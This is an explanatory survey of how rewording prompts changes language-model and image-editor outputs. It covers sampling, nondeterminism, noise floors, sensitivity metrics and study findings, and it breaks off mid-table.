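# How the wording of prompts and editing instructions changes the output of generative models, and how input attribution traces it

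## Two questions about a prompt: how much its wording matters, and which words matter

A generative model produces text, images or other material in response to a prompt, which is all the text the model receives for that output, including any fixed instructions a developer has added to the user's words. Two people who want the same thing will rarely type the same prompt, and they may get different results. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes across prompts that ask for the same thing, beyond the model's ordinary randomness. Input attribution scores each part of one prompt for its contribution to one output.

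Both ideas apply to language models, which take in and return text, and to instruction-based image editors. These editors take in an image and a written instruction, such as "make the sky overcast", and return a changed version of the image. The wording of the instruction can affect what the editor changes and what it leaves alone.

### From a prompt to an output

A language model splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then builds its reply one token at a time. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, set out the steps for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model maps each token to a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position,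 using the vectors at that position and the ones to its left. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which form the next-token distribution.

The model then draws a token at random according to the distribution, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

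pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can output only "Yes" or "No", with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to about 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.55 at temperature 2. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely, while raising it spreads probability more evenly.

Researchers often work with the logarithm of a probability, called the log probability. The log probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Log probabilities can also reveal changes that leave the visible answer the same. If a rewording lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.60, "Yes" is still the more likely answer, but its log probability has dropped from about −0.11 to −0.51. Liu and Chu define prompt sensitivity as the difference between the log probabilities of the same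 next token under two prompts with the same meaning. That difference need not be zero, because new words produce new tokens, which lead to different hidden states.

The same prompt often gives different outputs even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, and users can't see that. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the slight difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism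 in LLM Inference* describes the problem as especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs is significant for token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

Users also can't always set the temperature to 0. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not offer the setting, so the researchers ran the same task three times to see how much the results varied. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 software requirements.

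### Three sources of change

A model's output can change because the prompt asks for something else, because it asks for the same thing in different words, or because random sampling gave a different result. An experimenter can isolate only the randomness, by running an identical prompt twice. With a meaning-preserving variant, a reworded or reformatted prompt that asks for the same thing, a difference in output can come from the wording or the randomness. With a change of meaning, the difference can come from any of the three, since a new meaning needs new words.

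Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed how easily this misleads. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 clinical cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the first rate alone doesn't show that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

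In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues made four kinds of edit to 100 patient descriptions: swapping gender terms, removing them, adding hesitant phrases and adding colourful language. They tested each edit with three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit moved the answers more than repeated sampling of the unchanged prompt did. In 12 of those 14, however, it did not move them more than a paraphrase did, which a comparison with repeated sampling alone would have missed. Part of the drop from 14 to 2 arises because the paraphrase test used different statistics and was stricter. It still detected a strong effect when the models were asked whether the patient was male. Swapping the gender terms flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers to that question and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did.

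It can be hard to tell a change in wording from a change in meaning. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, used language models to rewrite thousands of trivia questions and looked for rewrites that turned a right answer into a wrong one. When asked for the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, Llama 3.1 correctly named Wayne Knight, but when asked in slightly different words, it answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star". The wording was clearly at fault here, since the second version explicitly asked for a name. Another pair is harder to judge. The original question asked at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewrite asked at which "geographical location". The model's answer to the rewrite, "Sudan's confluence", counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum, but the rewrite no longer asked for a city.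 Some of what researchers record as prompt sensitivity is an unnoticed change in meaning, and Yang and colleagues concede that their own paraphrases may not preserve meaning perfectly either.

The scoring method can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. A grading program that accepts only one exact string will mark a correct answer wrong when a reworded prompt leads the model to phrase it differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates (the fixed wording into which each question goes). Much of the apparent sensitivity came from this rigid scoring and shrank substantially when a language model graded the answers instead.

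### Why a rewording has to beat the noise floor

The noise floor is the variation in output between repeated runs of the same prompt. A difference can be attributed to rewording only if it is larger than this variation, because a smaller difference could have occurred without rewording.

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared the variation in output from repeating an identical prompt with the variation from slightly rewording it. The measure was the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs. At temperature 0, identical prompts scored 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, while reworded prompts scored 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, identical prompts scored 0.99 for both models and reworded ones scored 1.00. Rewording may have mattered just as much at that temperature, but the scores for identical prompts were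 too close to the maximum of 1 to show it. The measure is also crude, since it counts two replies as distinct even if they differ by one harmless synonym. Both models are small and by now old.

On tasks that have a right answer, the noise floor (the variation between identical runs) can be very low at temperature 0. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling a software function with the correct arguments. Over ten identical runs, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks changed from pass to fail or back. Four light rewordings, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools, barely changed the average scores (Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed between 80% and 82%), but they did change which tasks passed.

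Chen and colleagues conclude that rewording has many times the effect of rerun noise in all three models. However, they measure the effect of rewording on single tasks and rerun noise in the average over 150 tasks, and averages vary less. The standard deviations in their tables allow a fairer comparison. Two identical runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash disagreed on roughly 1% of tasks, and two different wordings disagreed on roughly 3 to 4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, both figures are about 1%, so rewording added little or nothing to the noise. The gap was very wide only for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

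Repeated runs of the same prompt vary more on open-ended tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 runs of each. Variation between runs of the same prompt on the same model made up 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. The choice of prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality, but this figure reflects more than wording, because several prompts asked for something different, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas or to act as the most creative person on the planet. Prompts with only minor changes, including a synonymous rewording and a version with spelling errors, scored about the same as the original.

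A study with few runs supports much weaker conclusions. In *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the baseline prompt and 7.97 with one rewording. Each average comes from ten responses, so chance may account for some of the gap.

### Ordinary and adversarial variation

A user might produce the rewordings described so far without trying, by making a typing mistake, choosing a different synonym, writing more or less formally or pasting in stray spaces. A software service called *perturber* (2026) generates such edits automatically. On 1,172 test questions, realistic typos lowered average accuracy by 2.30 percentage points, repeated characters by 1.88, easily confused words by 0.85 and extra spaces by 0.34.

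An adversarial prompt is one that a person has written, or a program has searched for, to make the model fail. Tests of ordinary variation measure how often staff at a hospital or law firm will get a different answer because of how they happened to phrase something. An adversarial search tests whether a determined attacker can find a phrasing that breaks the system, and one success in a million attempts is enough to show that they can. A researcher who tries a hundred ordinary rewordings and reports only the worst has also selected for failure, perhaps without intending to.

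### Sensitivity and attribution come apart

Prompt sensitivity is a property of a model over a set of prompts. Attribution scores belong to the words of one prompt and the output it produced. A request adapted from the medical data that Yang and colleagues used shows why neither can stand in for the other. Here it is in three phrasings:

- A: "My arms ache when I sneeze. Should I see a doctor?"
- B: "Should I see a doctor? My arms ache when I sneeze."
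- C: "Sneezing makes my arms ache. Should I go to a doctor?"

One simple way to attribute an answer to a phrase in the prompt is to delete the phrase and measure how much the output changes. The table shows the probability that each of three imaginary models answers "Yes" under each phrasing, and under phrasing A with "when I sneeze" deleted.

| Imaginary model | A | B | C | A without "when I sneeze" |
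|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The first and second models are equally steady across the three phrasings, so a sensitivity test could not distinguish them. But the first model's answer depends heavily on the mention of sneezing, while the second would give almost the same answer for any aching arms. Low sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't show which words the answer depends on.

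The first and third models give identical attribution results for phrasing A, but the third changes its advice when the patient uses phrasing C. No one could have predicted this from the scores for the words in A, because "sneezing makes" and "go to" do not occur in A.

High sensitivity to wording is nearly always unwelcome, but a high attribution score may be appropriate, since good advice about this patient should depend on the sneezing.

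Sensitivity to wording limits how far an attribution can be trusted. Deleting "when I sneeze" removes information, but it also changes the wording, and in a model as sensitive as the third one, the change in wording alone could account for some of the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. The MedQA experiment had the same problem. Without the paraphrased cases for comparison, a reader would have blamed the patient's gender for changes that an unrelated paraphrase produced almost as often.

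## Measuring how far rewording moves a language model

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers run a model on several variants of a prompt and summarize the differences in one number. Some measures compare average scores, some compare results on individual questions, and some compare the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The same model can look steady on one measure and very unsteady on another.

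### The gap between the best and the worst average

The simplest measure is the spread, which is the best average score minus the worst over a set of variants. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to estimate it for changes of formatting alone. The tool needs a task with known answers and a prompt format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …". Hand-written rules then generate equivalent formats by changing the capitals, the separators, the spacing and the numbering of lists. The labels keep their wording, so "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but never "Text". If m(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ, then

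spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ)

A spread of 10 points means that an unlucky choice of format can cost a user 10 points of accuracy.

Testing every format on every question takes many model runs, so FormatSpread works within a fixed number of runs. It tests formats on small batches of questions and keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. Before each batch, it draws a random value from every distribution and tests the format with the highest draw. It therefore returns often to promising formats but still tries uncertain ones. It uses half of the runs to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst.

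Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task in their main comparison. The spread they measured between the best and worst formats is a lower bound, because an untested format may do better or worse than all ten. Adding formats can only widen the spread, so spreads measured with different numbers of formats are not comparable.

The spread also hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers ten questions with two templates:

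| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |
| Template B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |

Both templates score 60%, so the spread is zero. But the model gets eight of the ten questions right with one template and wrong with the other, and gets only questions 5 and 6 right with both.

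### Flips on single questions

PromptSensiScore, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, introduced, catches these flips. For each question, it compares the results of every pair of variants:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On open-ended tasks, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a model judge (a language model that grades other models' outputs), so erratic grading can also raise the measured sensitivity. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all questions. When answers are either right or wrong, it is the chance that the model gets one of two randomly chosen variants of the same question right and the other wrong. PromptSensiScore is 0.8 in the example above, and Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a model as robust if it scores below 0.1.

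The highest possible score depends on the number of variants. With two variants it is 1, because they can disagree on every question. With the twelve that Zhuo and colleagues used on tasks with right answers, it is 0.55, because even an equal split of six right and six wrong makes only 36 of the 66 pairs disagree. The measure also doesn't count differences between wrong answers, so a model that gives twelve different wrong answers to a question scores 0, the same as a model that is right every time.

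*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two accuracies: the share of questions a model gets right under at least one wording, and the share it gets right under all of them. In the example these are 100% and 20%. Adding wordings can widen the gap between them but never narrow it. In the paper's tests, paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by 5 points or less, while up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, so changes in opposite directions do cancel out in practice.

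Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, compares the two views directly. The global span is the spread described above. The local span is the gap between the best and the worst score on a single question, averaged over all questions. Then

interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span

The fraction is 0 when one template is best on every question and another is worst on every question. It is 1 when the templates have equal averages but their results differ on individual questions, as in the example, where the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.8.

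Across 11 datasets and four models, the interaction fraction averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and on ANLI, where it judges whether one statement follows from another. On HellaSwag, where the model completes a passage, it was 15%, because a few templates did badly on all questions. Sadrieh describes the 54% as the part of the variability on single examples that comes from the interaction of template and example, though strictly it is a ratio of best-to-worst gaps, not a share of variance.

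The thesis also measures local variance, the variance of a question's scores across templates, averaged over questions. In the example, each of the eight flipping questions has a variance of 0.25, so the average is 0.20. Adding ten questions that the model fails with both templates would halve the average to 0.10, although the model would be no steadier. Sadrieh therefore also reports the average over only the "solvable" questions, which the model gets right with at least one template. That average would stay at 0.20.

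All of these numbers depend on how the researcher scores the answers. Sadrieh mainly scored them by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer, which can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently. A common alternative ignores the written answer and checks which of the listed options the model gives the highest probability. Sadrieh argues that this can hide sensitivity, because the right option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others. But *Flaw or Artifact?* lists scoring by probability among the methods that exaggerate sensitivity. Researchers who use only one scoring method can't tell which effect is larger in their own data.

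### Measures that need no right answer

POSIX, an index by Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measures how much the probability of a response changes when a variant replaces the prompt that produced it. The researcher takes N variants x₁ to x_N, and the model generates a response to each, y₁ to y_N. The model then computes how probable each response would have been under every other variant:

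ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) · |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ, and dividing by it makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all sets of variants in a dataset.

In the earlier example, where rewording lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.60, ψ is 0.41, meaning the probability changed by a factor of 1.5. POSIX also detects a switch from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

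Dividing by length can hide a large change in a single token. If a rewording makes one decisive token 20 times less likely but doesn't change the probabilities of the other 29 tokens in an answer, that comparison contributes only 0.10. POSIX also works on exact strings, so a harmless preference for a synonym can raise it. It requires access to the model's probabilities for a given text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of variants. Chatterjee and colleagues used 21 variants per question, which requires 420 comparisons for each question.

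Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification, where the model sorts texts into a fixed set of C classes. Both start from p̄ᵢ(x), the probability that the model gives to class i for text x, averaged over all the rewordings of the instructions. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) divided by its maximum:

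S(x) = − Σᵢ p̄ᵢ(x) ln p̄ᵢ(x) / ln C

The sensitivity is 0 if every wording leads to the same class with certainty, and 1 if all classes are equally likely on average across wordings. Suppose a model sorts questions into six types. It classifies a question as about a person with 15 of 30 wordings, and as about an entity with the other 15. The sensitivity is then ln 2 / ln 6, or 0.39.

Consistency compares two texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

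consistency(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σᵢ |p̄ᵢ(x) − p̄ᵢ(x′)|

If the model labels another question about a person as "person" with 24 wordings and "entity" with 6, that question's consistency with the question above is 0.7. Consistency, unlike sensitivity, requires correct labels, because the researcher has to know which texts belong together.

Sensitivity and consistency are most useful together. When both are high, rewording the prompt causes similar mistakes across the whole class, and Errica and colleagues advise tuning the prompt. When sensitivity is high and consistency is low, the mistakes vary from text to text, and the problem may lie in the model. Neither measures accuracy, since a model that always picks the same class has zero sensitivity and perfect consistency however often it is wrong.

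Sensitivity in this sense can also be high when rewording has no effect. If a model assigns equal probability to two classes under every wording, the average is as evenly split as in the example above, and the sensitivity is again 0.39. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to 0, so that each prompt gave a nearly fixed answer. Anyone who applies the formula to sampled answers would have to correct for the problem.

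A model can give the same answer under different prompt templates while relying on different parts of the question. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) therefore compares the combinations of input words that influence the output under each template. The result depends on how well the method identifies those combinations, which is an input attribution problem.

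### Separating phrasing from intent

A model that ignores its prompt will score well on every measure of consistency across rewordings. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, therefore measure how much a model's answers change with the meaning of a prompt as well as with its wording. They asked five models questions with numerical answers, such as how long a delivery route through San Francisco would take. In that example, they varied the user's intent by changing the number of stops, and rephrased each question without changing its intent. Each task had three intents, with 50 phrasings of each intent and 50 answers to each phrasing, for a total of 7,500 answers.

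If v is the answer, I the intent and p the prompt, the variance of the answers splits into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The variance in a model's answers can be split into variance between intents, between phrasings of the same intent, and between repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose two phrasings of a question about five stops get average answers of 50 and 70 minutes, and the same phrasings with ten stops get 110 and 130. The averages for the two intents are 60 and 120, so the variance between intents is 900. Each phrasing's average is 10 minutes from the average for its intent, so the variance between phrasings is 100. If repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the variance between them is 400. Intent then accounts for 64% of the total variance, phrasing for 7% and repetition for 29%.

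Larger models generally had a larger share for intent, but also a slightly larger share for phrasing. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest ratio of intent to intent plus phrasing in four of the five subject areas, although Kunievsky and Evans did not find it significantly more robust than the smaller models. One task asked how many trucks a given number of moving boxes would need. Neither rephrasing the question nor adding boxes changed the average answer of Llama 3.1 8B much. The 70B model's answers changed clearly with the number of boxes, but also varied more with the phrasing.

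The shares depend on the experimenter's choices. Comparing five stops with fifty, instead of with ten, would raise the share for intent even if the model handled wording the same way. The formula works only for numerical answers, but Kunievsky and Evans give a version based on entropy for categorical ones.

### Making variants and checking their meaning

These measures all assume that the variants ask for the same thing. Fixed rules are the safest way to ensure this. FormatSpread uses them to vary formatting, and Chatterjee and colleagues used them to add, drop, swap or mistype letters in up to eight tokens of a question. But rules can't reproduce the range of ways people phrase a request, so researchers also write variants by hand. *AlienBench*, which asks models to imagine alien creatures, avoids "extraterrestrial" in its hand-written variants because the word explicitly invites a departure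 from the familiar, and "animal" because it narrows the category.

Writing paraphrases by hand is too slow for large benchmarks. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase nearly 54,000 questions five times each, with instructions to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. Kunievsky and Evans had a model translate each prompt through two other languages and back into English. They generated 500 versions this way and kept the 50 that differed most from each other.

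Testing one variant of each type may not be enough, because a variant's type may not predict its effect well. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) sorted 50 prompts for model judges by six features, including length, choice of verb and the role given to the judge. None of the features predicted agreement between judges better than a random grouping did.

Faghih and colleagues describe one of the more careful ways to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. They discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since these barely tested rewording. They then used a model to check whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another, had to find that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs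 agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The human review matters because GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, and it could have missed its own mistakes. Kunievsky and Evans also used a single model for both tasks. Human judgment is imperfect too, as annotators in *Say It Another Way* (2025) often disagreed about whether a paraphrase was valid when it replaced words with synonyms or switched between active and passive voice.

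A single faulty paraphrase can make a model look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under nine wordings, but a tenth accidentally asks something else. The model answers the tenth correctly too, but that answer is marked against the original one. The results then differ for nine of the 45 pairs of wordings, which gives the question a PromptSensiScore of 0.2, twice the limit for a robust model. The effect on the spread can be worse, because one faulty template can set the minimum for a whole dataset. Sadrieh found a template that paired the prompt "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with the expected answer "other location". The prompt didn't list the categories to choose from, so Sadrieh removed this template and others like it.

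Some changes of meaning are harder to spot. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two gene-ranking prompts that seemed to call for the same list but differed slightly in emphasis, and it acknowledges that the outputs may have differed partly because the request had changed. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) replaced the names of a model judge's labels with neutral codes and kept their definitions word for word. The names evidently carried information missing from the definitions, because the judge's decisions changed considerably and it never used the code for questions that someone had posed but not answered.

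### Setting the noise floor

Even with perfect paraphrases, a measure can pick up the model's ordinary randomness. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of answering each question correctly, whatever the wording. Ten templates tested on 1,000 questions each would still show an average spread of nearly 5 points. PromptSensiScore would be 0.48, the chance that one of two answers is right and the other wrong. Noise affects measures on single questions more because they don't average it out.

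To estimate how much of the variation is noise, one can run a single unchanged prompt as many times as there are variants and compute the same measure on those runs. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) ran a similar check on models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Ten identical calls gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases. The 0.52 includes the noise, but because variances add, removing the noise lowers it only to about 0.51.

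Researchers who set the temperature to 0 still need this check. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, identical reruns at that setting changed between 3 and 7% of the judge's labels. Agreement between reruns, corrected for chance, was at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning lowered agreement to about 0.7.

When the gap is smaller, a statistical test is needed to judge whether it could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues tested whether the answers to the edited and unedited prompts were exchangeable, meaning that swapping answers between the two sets would make no statistical difference. One way to do this is to pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the gap is at least as large as the original one. Each model needs its own test. The two Llama models in their study had different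 noise floors, so a shift that is detectable in one could be undetectable in the other.

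## What rewording does to language models in practice

Early studies reported very large effects. Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompt formats on a Llama 2 model, and in another early test, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart. Paraphrases that had leaked into the training data might have explained some of the inconsistency, but *State of What Art?* (2024) found similar results with instructions that people wrote after training ended. Many newer tests report much smaller numbers because they compare a question's original wording with a single rewording, while the early figures compare the best and worst prompts.

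### Synonyms, sentence structure and typing errors

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of changing a question's vocabulary with those of changing its sentence structure. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite test questions, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words and rearranging the sentence, for example from active to passive voice. They then gave the original and rewritten questions to 23 models at temperature 0. The models ranged in size from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

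The first of the three tests, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. In the second, SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In the third, AMEGA, the model writes free-text answers about 20 clinical cases, and a model judge scores them out of 50. The table shows how much the average score fell.

| Test | Loss from synonyms | Loss from sentence structure |
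|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Synonyms lowered scores more on all three tests, and on MMLU the drop was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

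The paper's own example gives a reason to doubt the size of the MMLU gap. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes the right answer to "Ladder of necessities" and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a psychology student might also have trouble with the new ones. The rewriting model was told to preserve technical terms but evidently didn't always do so. On SQuAD, where it had to leave the answer in the passage untouched, the two kinds of change lowered scores by nearly the same amount.

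The loss from changing sentence structure may also be underestimated. Each rearrangement works only on certain sentences; changing active to passive, for example, requires a direct object. Questions without a suitable sentence were presumably left unchanged, which would pull the average loss toward zero.

The measured effect of rewording also depends on how answers are scored. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered the share of SQuAD answers that exactly matched the expected string by 4.2 points. A measure that gives partial credit for similar meaning fell by only 1.8 points, so some of the answers newly marked wrong were probably close to right.

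Typos and formatting changes seem to do less damage than changes in vocabulary, though the evidence on typos is mixed. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) cites studies in which models coped fairly well with typos, and others in which changing an instruction's verbs, nouns or conjunctions caused trouble. Kostić and colleagues cite Ackerman and colleagues (2024), who found that paraphrasing typically shifts results more than changing punctuation or capitals does. Kostić and colleagues also cite a study in which minor typos caused significant losses, but those typos were adversarial. These results come from different models and tests, so they support only a rough ranking.

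A rewording can also help. In Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), models that had learned to tell types of paraphrase apart rewrote the instructions for other tasks. The rewritten instructions raised results by an average of 6.4% in title generation, 6.3% in summarization and 6.0% in text completion. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, five of the 23 models did slightly better on AMEGA after a change of sentence structure, though none of those gains was significant. A benchmark's original wording is not necessarily the best one, so a score measured with it can be too low as well as too high.

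### Yes-or-no questions

Many applications need only a short decision from a model, so any change in the answer changes the decision. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, with five paraphrases of each question. The models ran at temperature 0 and had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither".

The first measure was the share of a question's paraphrases to which a model gave its most common answer. This share was about 90 or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All five models look fairly consistent on this measure.

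But a model that says "Yes" to nearly everything will agree with itself whatever the wording. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement between answers to the original questions and to their paraphrases, and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a model answers "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time. Two unrelated answers would agree in 82% of cases. If the model's answers to originals and paraphrases agree in 88% of cases, κ is only 0.33.

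On this measure, the five models split into two groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.665, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.642 and DeepSeek Reasoner 0.638, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.312 and 0.307. The two weaker models also gave the same answer to 92.9% of the prompts, which would be consistent with both models giving one particular answer to most questions.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be reasonable. One original question is whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include whether governments should eliminate tuition fees and whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". A person could say yes to the second paraphrase and no to the first without contradiction. A single author checked all 1,000 paraphrases, so no second reader could catch such cases.

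### Size and reasoning

Kostić and colleagues found that whether larger models are less affected by rewording depends on the test. They calculated the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and the drop in its score when words were replaced with synonyms. A value of 1 means that larger models always lose more, and −1 that they always lose less. The correlation was −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA, but 0.84 on MMLU. They conclude that scale can even be detrimental.

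The MMLU figure is misleading, however, because weak models' scores have little room to fall. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should score about 25%, and two of the smallest models scored only 13.3% and 25.7% on the original questions. The table instead gives the loss as a share of each model's points above 25%.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Loss from synonyms | Share of points above guessing |
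|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |

By this measure, the larger model does better in the Llama and Qwen families, but size makes no difference in Gemma. This is closer to the results on the other two tests. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes survey experiments with a similar pattern, in which larger models were generally more robust but every model still responded to paraphrases and to the order of the answer options. Overall, size seems to help a little, but not in every case.

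The evidence on reasoning models is weaker. GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B reason before they answer, yet synonyms lowered their MMLU scores by 9.3 and 9.7 points, about as much as for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason first. In the opinion study, the reasoning model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was among the steadiest, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was equally steady. Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and reasoning design matter more than size. Five models are too few to show this, particularly as the sizes of four of them are unpublished.

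### A finding that survived rewording

Researchers who report a behaviour in a model can reword their prompts to check that the behaviour doesn't depend on the wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to models released in 2026. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, describes everyday situations in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water at a splash area when an e-book reader falls in beside it. The model has to say which it would deal with first. Models often choose the dog, while four human raters chose the object every time.

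Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, keeping every fact and the order of the two options. Two other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning, read as natural English and really changed the wording, and either model could reject a rewrite. This left 262 rewrites, and Li and colleagues found no change of meaning in the 50 they read. Four models answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal.

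| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
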